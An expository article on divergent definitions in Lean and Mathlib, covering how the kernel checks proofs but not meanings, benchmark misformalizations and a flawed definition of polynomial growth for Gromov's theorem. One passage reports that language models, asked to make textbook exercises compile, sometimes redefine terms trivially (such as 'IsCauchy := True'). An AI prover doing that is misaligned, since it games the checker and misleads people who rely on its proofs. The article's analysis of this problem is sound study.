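# Definitions in formal mathematics that differ from the standard ones they are named after

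## What a checked proof does and does not say about its definitions

A proof assistant is a program that checks each step of a proof against the rules of a logic. Its users write the definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. Mathematicians use proof assistants to settle whether long arguments are correct, engineers use them to verify hardware and software, and AI developers use them to grade proofs produced by language models. The program does not check whether the definitions are the right ones. If a file defines "prime" in a way that no number theorist would accept, the program still checks the file's theorems about "primes", but those theorems are about some other set of numbers. A definition is divergent if it passes the check but differs from the intended notion, which is the concept that its author had in mind or that the source text describes. A theorem that depends on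 a divergent definition may be correct but mean something other than what readers think it means.

Much of the recent evidence on this problem comes from Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013, and from Mathlib, the shared mathematics library that Lean's users maintain. A Lean file that uses groups, limits or prime numbers normally imports Mathlib's definitions, but its author can also write a local definition for a single file or project.

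### Reading a Lean file

The following theorem is a shortened form of the first example in *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, the standard textbook by Avigad, de Moura and colleagues.

```
theorem and_commutative (p q : Prop) :
    p ∧ q → q ∧ p :=
  fun hpq => And.intro hpq.right hpq.left
```

In words, the theorem is that for any propositions p and q, if p and q both hold, then q and p both hold. The first line names the theorem and introduces p and q (`Prop` is Lean's type of propositions). The second line is the claim, which ends at `:=`. Everything after `:=` is the proof, which takes evidence `hpq` that p and q hold and joins the two halves of it, putting the right half first.

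If the third line were just `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof, Lean would still accept the file, with a warning. Benchmarks for AI provers consist largely of files with this placeholder. A benchmark file typically imports Mathlib, adds any local definitions the problem needs, states one theorem and ends in `sorry`, which the prover has to replace with a proof.

One such file, from the ProofNet benchmark, contains an exercise from Walter Rudin's analysis textbook. The task is to prove that any closed subset of a separable metric space consists of a perfect set together with at most countably many other points. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) compares two versions of it. Mathlib did not define perfect sets when ProofNet first appeared, so the earlier version defines them as closed sets that equal their sets of cluster points. The later version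 uses the predicate `Perfect`, which had been added to Mathlib by then. In both versions, the formal statement is the claim before `sorry` plus every definition that claim depends on.

### What the kernel checks

Before Lean checks a file, it translates the text into a much smaller core language and fills in whatever the user left implicit, a stage called elaboration. The kernel, a small program at the centre of the system, then checks the result. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation*, every new definition has to pass the kernel before Lean adds it to the environment, the stock of names that later lines may use. The documentation of Rocq, another proof assistant, describes the same design and explains that users only have to trust the kernel, so the tools that search for proofs may be large and may contain bugs. Programmers have also written independent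 versions of Lean's kernel, in Rust and in Lean itself, so that one can be used to check another.

Lean's kernel checks types. Every expression in Lean has a type. The number 3 has the type `Nat`, the expression `1 + 1 = 2` has the type `Prop`, and a proof of a proposition has that proposition as its type. The kernel can therefore check definitions and theorems in the same way. A definition has the form `def foo : α := bar`, where `foo` is the new name, `α` is its declared type and `bar` is the expression it stands for. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who write their own checkers, says that the name must be new, `α` must be a type and contain no loose variables, and the type that the kernel infers for `bar` must agree with `α`. In a theorem, `α` is the claim and `bar` is the proof, so if the inferred type agrees with `α`, the proof proves the claim.

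None of these conditions concerns the meaning of the word `foo`. Take a definition from the Lean textbook:

```
def double (x : Nat) : Nat := x + x
```

If the author had typed `x * x` by mistake, the kernel would still have accepted the definition, because the square of a natural number is also a natural number. The theorem `double 2 = 4` would even remain true. Lean reports an error if the right-hand side has the wrong type, for example if it is a proposition where the definition requires a number, but the kernel has no further test that could catch `x * x`.

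### Why a definition cannot cause a contradiction

This leniency worries newcomers. In *definitions are not proved*, a thread on the Lean community's forum, rzeta0 (2024) observed that theorems are proved but definitions are only asserted, and asked whether a definition might then contradict the axioms or another definition. Another user, Ilmārs Cīrulis, replied that definitions are only names for things, and that the biggest risk is naming worthless things.

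In the simple case, adding a definition cannot make a consistent system inconsistent. *Definitions and locutions* (John Harrison, 1996) reduces this case to the form c = t, where c is a new name and t is a complete expression in the existing language. Suppose someone used this definition to derive a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Replacing c with t throughout the derivation turns the definition into t = t, which is always true, and keeps the other steps valid. The last line never contained c, so it is still 0 = 1. The contradiction could therefore already be derived without the definition.

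The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) gives exact versions of two properties that logicians call conservativeness and eliminability. A definition is conservative if every formula of the old language that is provable with the definition is also provable without it. It satisfies eliminability if every formula that contains the new name is provably equivalent to some formula that does not. Eliminability means that a theorem about the name is a theorem about the expression that defines it, whatever the name suggests.

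Both properties depend on t being well formed. The encyclopedia gives the example of a predicate G for which "x is G" means "x is greater than y and less than 10", where nothing fixes y. Setting y to 0 makes 5 a G, and setting y to 7 makes it not a G, which is a contradiction. Circular definitions can also lead to contradictions. For example, a function f with f(n) = f(n) + 1 would give 0 = 1. Lean rejects the first definition because y refers to nothing. It rejects the second because it has to translate every recursive definition into a form that is certain to terminate, and no such translation of this f exists.

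Lean's *Design*, an early note on the system, states without qualification that definitions and theorems cannot make a consistent environment inconsistent, whereas axioms can. A reader can always replace a defined name with the expression that defines it, but an axiom has no such expression.

A definition that the kernel accepts can still be wrong about how mathematicians use the term. The kernel treats every definition as stipulative, meaning that it gives a term a meaning whether or not that meaning agrees with earlier use. But an author who names a predicate `Perfect` nearly always intends a descriptive definition, which is also supposed to fit existing usage and is open to objection if it doesn't. People who later read theorems about the predicate expect the same fit. Only a comparison with mathematical usage can show whether the definition fits, and that usage is not part of the kernel's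 input.

### A one-step proof of "GoldbachConjecture"

Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is the claim that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. In the same forum thread Daniel Weber offered this proof of it:

```
def GoldbachConjecture : Prop := 1 + 1 = 2

theorem goldbach : GoldbachConjecture := rfl
```

Lean accepts both lines. The first declares a proposition, and `1 + 1 = 2` is a proposition, so the types agree. The second line requires a proof of `GoldbachConjecture`. The kernel replaces that name with its definition, computes `1 + 1`, and gets the same number on both sides, so `rfl`, which stands for "a thing equals itself", is a complete proof.

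What the kernel has certified is that the proposition to which this file attaches the name `GoldbachConjecture` is true. That proposition is 1 + 1 = 2, so the certificate is correct and the kernel has made no error. It has certified nothing about even numbers or primes, which the file does not mention. A faithful definition would look more like this:

```
def GoldbachConjecture : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, 2 < n → Even n →
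    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ n = p + q
```

If `GoldbachConjecture` were defined to mean that every even natural number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, the line `theorem goldbach : GoldbachConjecture` would stay exactly the same, but `rfl` would no longer prove it.

Weber himself said that nobody would be fooled by his version, but that other definitions can be wrong in much subtler ways. Headlines of this form do occur in serious work, however. *MechAlign* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 201 main results from Lean projects that accompany 173 of OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts. One of the results, about hyperbolic groups, has the headline `theorem main : MainStatement`, from which a reader can learn nothing about the result's content.

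Stricter checks on a proof do not show whether its definitions match the standard ones. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom on which a theorem depends, so it reveals a `sorry` even in a distant lemma, but it finds no problem with Weber's `goldbach`, which depends on no axioms. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes increasingly demanding checks, up to tools that compare a proof with a trusted statement. It separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and every check assumes that someone has already settled the meaning. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026), which describes a large geometry project, concludes that an axiom report should always accompany the exact statement, since a clean proof of the wrong statement is no evidence for the intended theorem.

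### Which definitions a reader has to trust

Harrison remarks that "the whole significance of a theorem may subsist in the definitions it depends on". A large project may contain thousands of definitions, though, and most of them have no bearing on what its main theorem means. Imagine a proof of the faithful Goldbach statement that uses two lemmas, one of which needs an auxiliary notion called `GoodRange`. The tree of dependencies would look like this:

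```
goldbach
├── statement
│   └── GoldbachConjecture      (this file)
│       ├── Even                (Mathlib)
│       └── Nat.Prime           (Mathlib)
│           └── Irreducible     (Mathlib)
│               └── IsUnit      (Mathlib)
└── proof
    ├── lemma large_numbers
    │   └── GoodRange           (this file)
    └── lemma small_numbers
```

The upper branch determines what the theorem means. Mathlib defines a prime natural number as an irreducible one, and an irreducible element as one that is not a unit and has no factorization into two non-units. (A unit is an element with a multiplicative inverse. The only natural number that is a unit is 1.) A mistake in `IsUnit`, four steps below the theorem, would change the meaning of `Nat.Prime` and therefore of `goldbach`.

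A wrong definition in the lower branch, which serves only the proof, cannot change what a finished proof proves. Even if `GoodRange` is badly named, or its author got the textbook notion wrong, the lemma about large numbers is still true of whatever `GoodRange` stands for, and the kernel has checked that the headline follows. Replacing `GoodRange` with its underlying expression throughout the proof would leave the headline unchanged. A wrong definition here can stop a proof from going through, but Lean reports that failure. A reader therefore needs to trust the headline statement and the definitions it depends on, directly or indirectly, but does not need to trust the lemmas that serve only the proof.

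Shen and colleagues turn this rule into a procedure. Their tool starts with the declarations that appear in the elaborated statement. For each definition, it adds the declarations that appear in the definition's type and body, and for each structure (a bundle of data and conditions), it adds those that appear in the conditions. It repeats this until it finds nothing new. It never follows the proof of a theorem, and when it reaches a Mathlib declaration, it records the name and type and goes no deeper. The resulting set is much smaller than the dependency closure that *Proof Perplexity* (2026) defines, which contains every declaration that the kernel must have checked before it accepts a theorem.

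In the hyperbolic-group project, the files behind the main theorem contain 4,550 declarations, but only 24 of them, including the theorem itself, determine its meaning. Reading those 24 also reveals a discrepancy that no reader could have found from the headline alone. The manuscript claims that a certain two-dimensional complex (a shape made of points, edges and triangles) exists, but the Lean statement doesn't require the complex to be two-dimensional. The structure `FiniteComplex` contains a number `n` that counts the vertices, though a hurried reader could mistake it for the dimension. OpenAI documents this omission in its own notes on the project.

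Across all 201 results, a statement depends on a median of 17 project declarations. The middle half of the results depend on between 7 and 38, and the largest depends on 1,041. A careful person could read all the declarations for a typical result in an afternoon, but probably could not read those for the largest in a week. The study is preliminary, and its counts understate the reading for anyone who wants to check Mathlib's definitions too. The hyperbolic-group statement, for example, refers to 152 library declarations, and the tool does not follow their dependencies. Of 200 theorems that Shen and colleagues took from a formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, 64 depend on no project definitions, but each of these still refers to between 4 and 130 library declarations.

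Some dependencies are also invisible on the page. A plus sign in Lean is notation, and Lean uses type classes to work out which operation it denotes from the types around it. A project can also add its own notation. *The Lean Language Reference* therefore advises readers who doubt a theorem's meaning to investigate the statement and all the definitions it refers to, with particular attention to custom notation and type classes. *Type Checking in Lean 4* points out that someone could deliberately mislead readers by redefining a dependency so deep that no referee will check it, or by replacing a letter in a familiar name with a Unicode character that looks the same. Such declarations are logically sound, and a minimal checker does not protect against them.

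## When a definition counts as different from the standard one

A formal definition is divergent, relative to a theorem, if it disagrees with the intended notion on at least one object in the theorem's range. The range consists of the objects the theorem is about, such as all natural numbers or all closed subsets of a separable metric space. Two versions of a predicate like "prime" disagree on an object if it satisfies only one of them, and two versions of a function disagree on an input if they give different values for it.

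Whether a mistake in a definition affects a theorem depends on which inputs the theorem covers. If `double` is mistyped as `x * x` instead of `x + x`, the two versions agree only at 0 and 2. The mistake doesn't affect `double 2 = 4`, but it makes the theorem that `double n` is even for all n false, because 1 × 1 is 1. A single disagreement among the inputs covered is enough for the definition to count as different. It often occurs at a boundary case, an extreme or degenerate input such as zero, the empty set or the trivial group.

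For constructed objects, agreement between definitions has to be looser than equality. *Redoing definitions in the Lean Mathematical Library* (Baanen, 2025) points out that mathematicians can see the real numbers as equivalence classes of Cauchy sequences, as Dedekind cuts or as the unique uniformly complete Archimedean field, but must pick one definition to use on a computer. A Cauchy class and a Dedekind cut are different sets, but a one-to-one correspondence between the two number systems preserves addition, multiplication and order. A theorem about arithmetic and order therefore holds in both or in neither, so picking one construction doesn't count as diverging from the standard definition.

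### Wrong statements with sound definitions

A misformalization is a formal statement that does not faithfully express the intended mathematical statement. It can result from a divergent definition or from a mistake in the theorem's own hypotheses or quantifiers. Ammanamanchi and colleagues mention a formal version of Erdős problem 480 that had the condition m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0. That statement would be wrong even if every term in it had its standard meaning, so the fix is to edit the theorem rather than the definitions.

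A single file can have both a missing hypothesis and a divergent definition. A problem from the 1991 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad gives 997 points in a plane, colours the midpoint of every two points red, and asks for a proof that there are at least 1991 red points. An early version in CombiBench, a benchmark of 100 combinatorics problems, did not require the points to be distinct, so 997 copies of one point were a counterexample. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list the file for this missing hypothesis, but its definition of `red_points` also differed from the problem's. It paired each point with itself as well as with the others, so it counted the original points as red. For 997 equally spaced points on a line, this gave 1993 red points instead of 1991. The corrected version requires the points to be distinct and removes the self-pairs from the definition.

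Sometimes it is unclear whether an error lies in a definition or in the theorem that uses it. Another CombiBench problem concerns an infinite word with minimal period N, and its formal version required that no N' < N be a period. Mathlib counts c as a period of f if f(x + c) = f(x) for all x, which makes 0 a period of every function, so no word could satisfy the requirement. The error could lie in the theorem, which omits the condition 0 < N', or in Mathlib's definition, which allows a period that mathematicians normally exclude. The theorem is the more natural place to locate it, since adding the missing condition fixes the problem and the library definition is useful as it stands.

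### Definitions that look different but agree

The earlier ProofNet version of Rudin's exercise defines perfect sets through cluster points, while the later one uses `Perfect`, which means closed and without isolated points. In the usual sense, x is a cluster point of a set A if every neighbourhood of x contains a point of A other than x. A set is closed exactly when it contains all its cluster points, and it has no isolated points exactly when each of its points is a cluster point. A closed set without isolated points therefore equals its set of cluster points, and nLab, an online mathematics wiki, characterizes perfect sets the same way.

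This argument depends on the words "other than x itself". Mathlib has one predicate with that exclusion, `AccPt`, and one without it, `ClusterPt`. Mathlib's *Definitions about filters in topological spaces* warns that the two differ and that terminology varies. The thesis *Reduction of the Number of Quantifiers in Real Analysis through Infinitesimals* (2008), for example, reserves "cluster point" for the version with the exclusion and uses "adherent point" for the other. A lemma in Dedecker's *Characterization of `ClusterPt` by closure* (2023) implies that the points satisfying `ClusterPt` for a set are exactly the points of its closure. A closed set equals its closure, so "closed and equal to its set of `ClusterPt` points" would only mean "closed". Rudin's exercise would then be trivial, with the given set as the perfect part and the empty set as the countable part. Ammanamanchi and colleagues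 describe the two ProofNet encodings as interchangeable on paper, but anyone who relies on this example should check which predicate the earlier file contains.

Mathlib's definition of a limit looks even less like the textbook one. In a first analysis course, a sequence u converges to x if for every ε > 0 there is an a such that u(b) lies within ε of x for all b ≥ a. Mathlib uses filters instead. A filter on a set X is a collection of subsets of X that contains X itself, the intersection of any two members, and every subset of X that includes a member. *Topology*, a chapter of a Lean tutorial, describes the two filters needed here:

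- `atTop` contains every set of natural numbers that includes all the numbers from some a onwards.
- `𝓝 x` contains every set of real numbers that includes an interval (x − ε, x + ε).

A function converges to a filter G along a filter F if, for every set V in G, the set of inputs it maps into V is in F. When G is `𝓝 x` and F is `atTop`, this is equivalent to the textbook condition that every interval around x contains all terms of the sequence from some point onwards. Checking intervals is enough because every set in `𝓝 x` includes one around x.

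Filters let Mathlib cover two-sided limits, one-sided limits and limits at infinity with one definition, but each statement still has to use the right filter. The textbook limit of f(t) as t approaches a usually ignores the value at a. Using `𝓝 a` for the inputs would include that value and require f(a) to equal the limit.

### What equivalence costs

On paper, a mathematician can switch between equivalent definitions without extra work. In Lean, a lemma about `Perfect` does not apply to a set described by a different definition until someone proves that the two definitions are equivalent.

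Some of these proofs are very short. A Lean version of the textbook *Introduction to Real Analysis, Volume I* shows in one line that the book's open sets are Mathlib's open sets, because Mathlib already has the needed lemma. *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026), which formalizes a probability textbook, proves that the book's Lebesgue integral agrees with Mathlib's and then uses the library's results. Sometimes an implication in one direction is enough. Mathlib's version of one theorem requires only pairwise independence, while textbooks usually state it for mutually independent variables, so the formalization had to prove only that mutual independence implies pairwise independence.

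*TaoBench* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse AI provers do with nonstandard definitions. It took 150 exercises from Terence Tao's Lean companion to his textbook *Analysis I*, which builds many concepts from scratch, and paired each with an equivalent Mathlib version. With 128 attempts per problem, the best specialized prover, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, solved 109 of the Mathlib versions but only 74 of Tao's. The average drop across five prover configurations was about 26 percentage points. GPT-5.1, a general model, solved 97 of the Mathlib versions and 78 of Tao's with eight attempts per problem. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may lose less. Taylor and colleagues conclude that provers generalize poorly across definitions. That is probably part of the explanation, but Mathlib also includes many proved lemmas about its own definitions, and a prover working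 with Tao's may have to prove similar facts itself.

Their translations also show how hard it is to tell whether two definitions are equivalent. GPT-5.1 wrote the Mathlib versions, and a further GPT-5.1 check removed any it classified as not equivalent. Human experts still found 33 issues in the translations, many of them subtle.

Some systems give no credit for equivalence. *AIProver* (2026), a system that formalizes research mathematics, instructs its model to use the library's name for a notion wherever the library has one. It scores a statement that spells out the property instead as a different statement, even if the two are mathematically equivalent. This standard is stricter than divergence, because an equivalent definition agrees with the intended notion on every object.

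### When there is no single standard

A mathematical term can have more than one accepted meaning. Some mathematicians count 0 as a natural number and others do not, and neither group is mistaken. Lean's type ℕ includes 0, which matters only when someone formalizes a text that excludes it.

One problem in the FormalMath benchmark concerns a sequence in which, for every positive integer n, the terms a_d over all divisors d of n add up to 2ⁿ. The task is to prove that n divides a_n. The Lean version imposes the condition on every n in ℕ, including 0. Mathlib gives 0 an empty set of divisors, so at n = 0 the sum is 0, while 2⁰ is 1. The hypothesis therefore implies 0 = 1, so no sequence satisfies it and the theorem is vacuously true. The definition of ℕ is fine, but the hypothesis should have been restricted to positive integers.

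The Fourier transform, which breaks a function into frequencies, is the example that Chow (2025), in *Mathlib as a source of definitions*, takes from a survey of mathematical conventions. Two common normalizations are:

```
F₁(ξ) = ∫ f(x) e^(−2πixξ) dx
F₂(ξ) = ∫ f(x) e^(−ixξ) dx  =  F₁(ξ / 2π)
```

F₁ and F₂ give different values for almost every function, but each is a rescaling of the other, so any theorem about F₁ has a counterpart about F₂ with different constants. For example, F₁ preserves the total energy of a function (the integral of its squared absolute value), while F₂ multiplies it by 2π. Either choice is fine if the author states it and adjusts the constants. The definition is divergent if the source text uses F₂ but the file pairs the text's formulas with F₁.

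Perfect sets raise a similar difficulty, because textbooks disagree about whether the empty set is perfect. *Aspects of Classical Descriptive Set Theory* (2013) requires a perfect set to be nonempty. *Solutions of martingale problems for Lévy-type operators and stochastic differential equations* (2012) does not, so its theorem that perfect subsets of ℝᵈ are uncountable has to specify "non-empty". Mathlib's *Perfect Sets* notes that the library also allows a perfect set to be empty.

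Whether the empty set counts as perfect can determine whether a theorem is true. *Aspects of Classical Descriptive Set Theory* gives a set the "perfect set property" if it is countable or has a perfect subset. Its example of a set without the property is a Bernstein set, which is uncountable but has no uncountable closed subset. If this definition were written in Lean with Mathlib's `Perfect`, every set would have the property, because Mathlib counts the empty set as perfect and the empty set is a subset of every set. Rudin's exercise, by contrast, explicitly allows the perfect part to be empty, and would otherwise be false for a set with a single point.

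In Chow's thread, Alex Meiburg named graphs, trees and polygons as terms with many inequivalent meanings, and David Michael Roberts counted at least three definitions of "proper map". Equivalence can also depend on the axioms. Chow noted that some formulations of the continuum hypothesis are equivalent only if one assumes the axiom of choice. Mathlib assumes it, so these formulations are equivalent there. It is sensible to compare a formal definition with the one in the source text. If the source gives none, the formalizer should state which definition the file uses.

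### Whether Mathlib should be the reference

A single agreed reference would remove much of this trouble, and in December 2025 Lean users debated whether Mathlib should be one. The debate grew out of a post, *AI-discovered proof on psi-integrals (with Lean formalizat.)* (Schmitt, 2025), in which Schmitt, who had no previous experience with Lean, presented a formalization that AI tools had written for him. In the replies, Kevin Buzzard wrote that Mathlib should end up as a "canonical" source for every mathematical definition in use today. Eric Vergo saw this as a way to prevent fragmentation. As AI-written projects multiply, reviewers may fall behind, and people may build on each other's definitions before anyone has reviewed them for Mathlib. Chow also saw the appeal, arguing that several equivalent definitions of a term do little harm but inequivalent ones could lead to subtle errors, so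 everyone has a reason to stick to one.

Chow nevertheless thought the idea could go too far. Mathlib assigns the Riemann zeta function a value at 1, where it is undefined, as it does for many functions outside their usual domains. No mathematician would accept that value as part of a canonical definition. He argued more broadly that mathematical notions do not belong to any one foundation. A group in Lean is a different formal object from a group in set theory, yet mathematicians mean the same thing by "group" in both. He cited John Conway's "Mathematicians' Liberation Movement", a call to avoid tying mathematics too tightly to one axiomatic framework.

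Buzzard replied that Sylow's theorems, basic results about finite groups, don't depend on such wiring. Chow took this as agreement, since anyone formalizing a notion in Lean has to choose some wiring that the notion itself lacks. He accepted that people rarely dispute whether a formalization captures the intended notion, but cited Sergei Artemov as an exception. Artemov has argued that the standard formalization of "consistency" is not what David Hilbert had in mind. He offers a proof within Peano arithmetic that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out such a proof under the standard formalization.

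James E. Hanson called the idea of a canonical source ridiculous. He argued that concepts can go decades without settling into one form, and that Mathlib often departs from normal usage for technical reasons. It separates groups written with + from groups written with ×, so the real numbers under addition are technically not a "group" in Mathlib. It also has two notions of the dual of a Banach space, whereas analysts think of one object with several topologies. It accommodates little constructive mathematics or mathematics without the axiom of choice.

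Aaron Hill said that every mathematical definition could have a canonical counterpart in Mathlib, even if not everything in Mathlib corresponds to a meaningful definition. Schmitt suggested giving a notion several closely connected definitions, with good ways to convert between them. Oliver Nash answered that Mathlib already does this in places, but that it scales badly. If a lemma has five assumptions and each has two equivalent forms, the lemma has 32 variants, so a user has about a 3% chance of finding the one they need.

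Hanson's examples are good reasons not to let Mathlib decide what mathematical words mean, but weaker reasons not to use it as a standard of comparison. An additive group is a group in different notation, so the theorems carry over, and the value of zeta at 1 matters only if a theorem's range includes 1. Mathlib is already used as a standard in practice. The Lean project's benchmark lean-eval asks for problems that people can state mostly with existing Mathlib definitions. Gusakov and Nelson (2025), in *Structuring Definitions in Mathematical Libraries*, write that inclusion in a community library typically indicates that a definition is "good", but they judge quality partly by convenience. Contributors test candidate definitions by proving standard theorems with them and discard the unwieldy ones. This is some evidence that the remaining definitions match the standard ones, but it does not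 compare them with any particular textbook.

### Why a divergence can go unnoticed

If a library documents that a definition is narrower than usual, readers can take that into account. A divergence is silent when neither the author nor the reader is warned of it. Lean gives no warning, because the file compiles. Taylor and colleagues found that language models asked to make a textbook exercise compile may change its meaning to do so. Their example is the line `abbrev Sequence.IsCauchy := True`, which makes the claim that a sequence is Cauchy (that its terms eventually get arbitrarily close to one another) trivially true. The exercise still contains the name `IsCauchy`, so a reader who looks only at the theorem has no reason to suspect the change.

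The proof may not expose the problem either, since a missing property causes trouble only if some step needs it. In *Accumulation point*, however, Mehta (2022) noticed that his statement of the identity theorem of complex analysis was false and asked on the forum what he had misunderstood. The theorem is that an analytic function on a connected open set is zero everywhere on that set if it is zero on a subset that has an accumulation point there. Mehta expressed "accumulation point" with the predicate now called `ClusterPt`, which a point satisfies even for the set containing only itself. The function f(z) = z, which is zero only at 0, is therefore a counterexample to his statement.

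The same confusion could easily go unnoticed in another file. Suppose an author uses `ClusterPt` to define perfect sets and so, without realizing it, defines closed sets. The theorem that the union of two perfect sets is perfect can still be proved, because the union of two closed sets is closed, so an author who needs only that theorem will never notice the mistake. But the theorem that a nonempty perfect subset of ℝᵈ is uncountable becomes false, because a single point is now a counterexample.

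## How a wrong definition changes what a theorem says

Writing "closed" in place of "perfect" in a definition damages some theorems but not others. The effect depends on whether the wrong definition includes too many objects or too few, and on whether the property is a hypothesis or a conclusion of the theorem.

### Narrower and wider definitions

Let D be the predicate that the file defines and D* the intended one. D is narrower than D* if every object that satisfies D also satisfies D*, but not the other way round. D is wider than D* if D* is narrower than D. For example, "closed" is wider than "perfect". As before, only objects in the theorem's range count.

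Most theorems have the form "every x that satisfies the hypothesis also satisfies the conclusion". If the hypothesis uses a definition that is narrower than the standard one, the theorem covers fewer objects. The written theorem is then weaker than the intended one, meaning it follows from the intended theorem but does not imply it. A wider definition adds objects and makes the theorem stronger. If the definition is in the conclusion, the effects are reversed, because the theorem claims more about each x when the definition is narrower and less when it is wider.

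The examples in this table use two theorems about prime numbers: every prime p divides 2ᵖ − 2, and every whole number n > 1 has a prime factor.

| D compared with D* | Position of D | Written theorem | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower | Hypothesis | Weaker | If "prime" means "odd prime", the theorem about 2ᵖ − 2 leaves out p = 2. |
| Wider | Hypothesis | Stronger | If "prime" means "prime or 1", the theorem about 2ᵖ − 2 also covers p = 1. |
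| Narrower | Conclusion | Stronger | If "prime" means "odd prime", the theorem about factors is false, because 8 has no odd prime factor. |
| Wider | Conclusion | Weaker | If "prime" means "prime or 1", the theorem about factors is trivial, because 1 divides every n. |
| Incomparable | Either | In general, neither | If "prime" means "odd prime or 1", the theorem about 2ᵖ − 2 covers 1 but leaves out 2. |

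Two predicates are incomparable if each includes an object that the other excludes. A proof about the wrong one may then cover only some of the objects the author intended, along with others the author did not intend.

A proof of a stronger theorem also proves the intended one. For instance, if the written definition D is a wider hypothesis than the intended definition D*, any x that satisfies D* also satisfies D, so the written theorem applies to it. A proof of a weaker theorem leaves part of the intended claim unproved. A counterexample to a weaker theorem also refutes the intended one, but a counterexample to a stronger theorem may be an object that the intended theorem doesn't cover. For example, if 1 counts as prime, the theorem that every prime has exactly two divisors is false, but the only counterexample is 1.

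Omitting a hypothesis from a theorem, like widening one, makes the theorem stronger and sometimes false, as with the 997 points that did not have to be distinct. Omitting part of the conclusion makes the theorem weaker and therefore easier to prove, as when a formal version of an olympiad inequality leaves out the question of when equality occurs. Ammanamanchi and colleagues attribute this second effect to missing hypotheses, which is incorrect.

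One of the audit's examples shows that the stronger theorem can also be true. An exercise in Sheldon Axler's linear algebra textbook asks, for a linear map T on a finite-dimensional space V, for a subspace U that meets the null space of T only in 0 and that T maps onto the whole range of T. The ProofNet version omits "finite-dimensional", which the audit calls essential. The Lean theorem is still true without it, because Mathlib includes the axiom of choice, which gives every subspace of any vector space a complement, and a complement of the null space is a suitable U. Anyone who proves this stronger theorem has also solved the exercise.

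### Definitions in less obvious positions

When a predicate is nested several levels deep in other definitions, it is harder to see whether it acts as a hypothesis or a conclusion. Each "not" in front of it reverses its role, and so does each "if" clause that contains it. In "there exists an x that satisfies D", D acts as a conclusion, so a narrower D makes the claim stronger.

In an "if and only if" theorem about a defined property, the property is a hypothesis in one direction and a conclusion in the other. A definition that is too narrow or too wide therefore weakens one direction and strengthens the other.

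The same reasoning often applies to a function whose definition makes its values too large or too small. The early CombiBench file on the 997 points counted the original points as red along with the midpoints. The conclusion to be proved is that there are at least 1991 red points, so counting extra points makes it weaker. If the conclusion were an upper bound, the same mistake would make it stronger. The file also lacked a hypothesis, which made the theorem false. Adding only that hypothesis would have left a true theorem that was easier than the problem.

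### A bound that failed at zero

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, 1,642 of them open research problems. One file in the collection covers a theorem about infinite groups that Mikhael Gromov proved in 1981, and an early version of the file defined polynomial growth incorrectly.

A finite set S generates a group if every element of the group is a product of members of S and their inverses. Such a product is called a word, and its length is the number of factors. The growth function counts the elements that can be written as words of length at most n. For the integers under addition, with S = {1}, these are the integers from −n to n, so the growth function is 2n + 1. In *Groups of polynomial growth and expanding maps* (Gromov, 1981), a finitely generated group has polynomial growth if there are positive numbers C and d such that, for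 every r ≥ 1, at most C·rᵈ elements can be written as words of length at most r.

The Lean definition asks for a finite generating set S, a real number C > 0 and a natural number d that satisfy a bound. Only the bound changed between the two versions:

```
-- first version
∀ n : ℕ, (GrowthFunction S n : ℝ) ≤ C * (n : ℝ) ^ d

-- corrected version
∀ n > 0, (GrowthFunction S n : ℝ) ≤ C * (n : ℝ) ^ d
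```

Since ℕ includes 0, the first version also requires the bound to hold at n = 0. According to the documentation in Google DeepMind's *Gromov's theorem on groups of polynomial growth*, `GrowthFunction S n` counts the elements that words of length at most n can reach. The empty word has length 0 and produces the identity, so the growth function at 0 is at least 1, and the bound there requires 1 ≤ C·0ᵈ.

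If d is 1 or more, 0ᵈ is 0 and the requirement becomes 1 ≤ 0, which is false, so d must be 0. In Lean, as in most of algebra, 0⁰ is 1, so n⁰ is 1 for every n and the condition becomes that the growth function never exceeds the constant C.

Only a finite group can satisfy that condition. If a group had more than C elements, we could choose a finite set of more than C elements and write each one as a word. If the longest of these words has length n, the growth function at n exceeds C, which contradicts the bound. Conversely, every finite group satisfies the first version, since S can be the whole group, d can be 0 and C can be the number of elements, so `HasPolynomialGrowth` was true of exactly the finite groups.

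This is much narrower than polynomial growth. The growth function of the integers is at most 3n for every n ≥ 1, so the integers have polynomial growth in Gromov's sense. They failed the first version only because of n = 0, where the growth function is 1 and the bound 3n is 0.

The file's version of Gromov's theorem is that a finitely generated group has polynomial growth if and only if it is virtually nilpotent. Nilpotent groups include all commutative groups. A group is virtually nilpotent if it has a nilpotent subgroup of finite index, meaning that finitely many shifted copies of the subgroup cover the group. The mistake affected the two directions of this equivalence differently.

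- **From polynomial growth to virtually nilpotent.** This is the main theorem of Gromov's paper. His proof builds a limit of metric spaces and applies a deep theorem by Montgomery and Zippin about the symmetries of such spaces. With the first version of the definition, the claim was only that every finite group is virtually nilpotent. The proof takes one line, because the subgroup that contains only the identity is nilpotent and has finite index in any finite group.
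- **From virtually nilpotent to polynomial growth.** Gromov treats this direction as already known. With the first version, the claim was that every finitely generated virtually nilpotent group is finite. This is false, and the integers are a counterexample.

The equivalence was therefore false, and anyone who tried to prove it would have got stuck on the easier direction. If the file had contained only the difficult direction, Lean would have accepted the one-line proof under the name of Gromov's theorem. Stating both directions gives some protection against this kind of mistake, because a definition that is too narrow or too wide makes one direction stronger than intended. The protection isn't complete, since the stronger claim may still be true.

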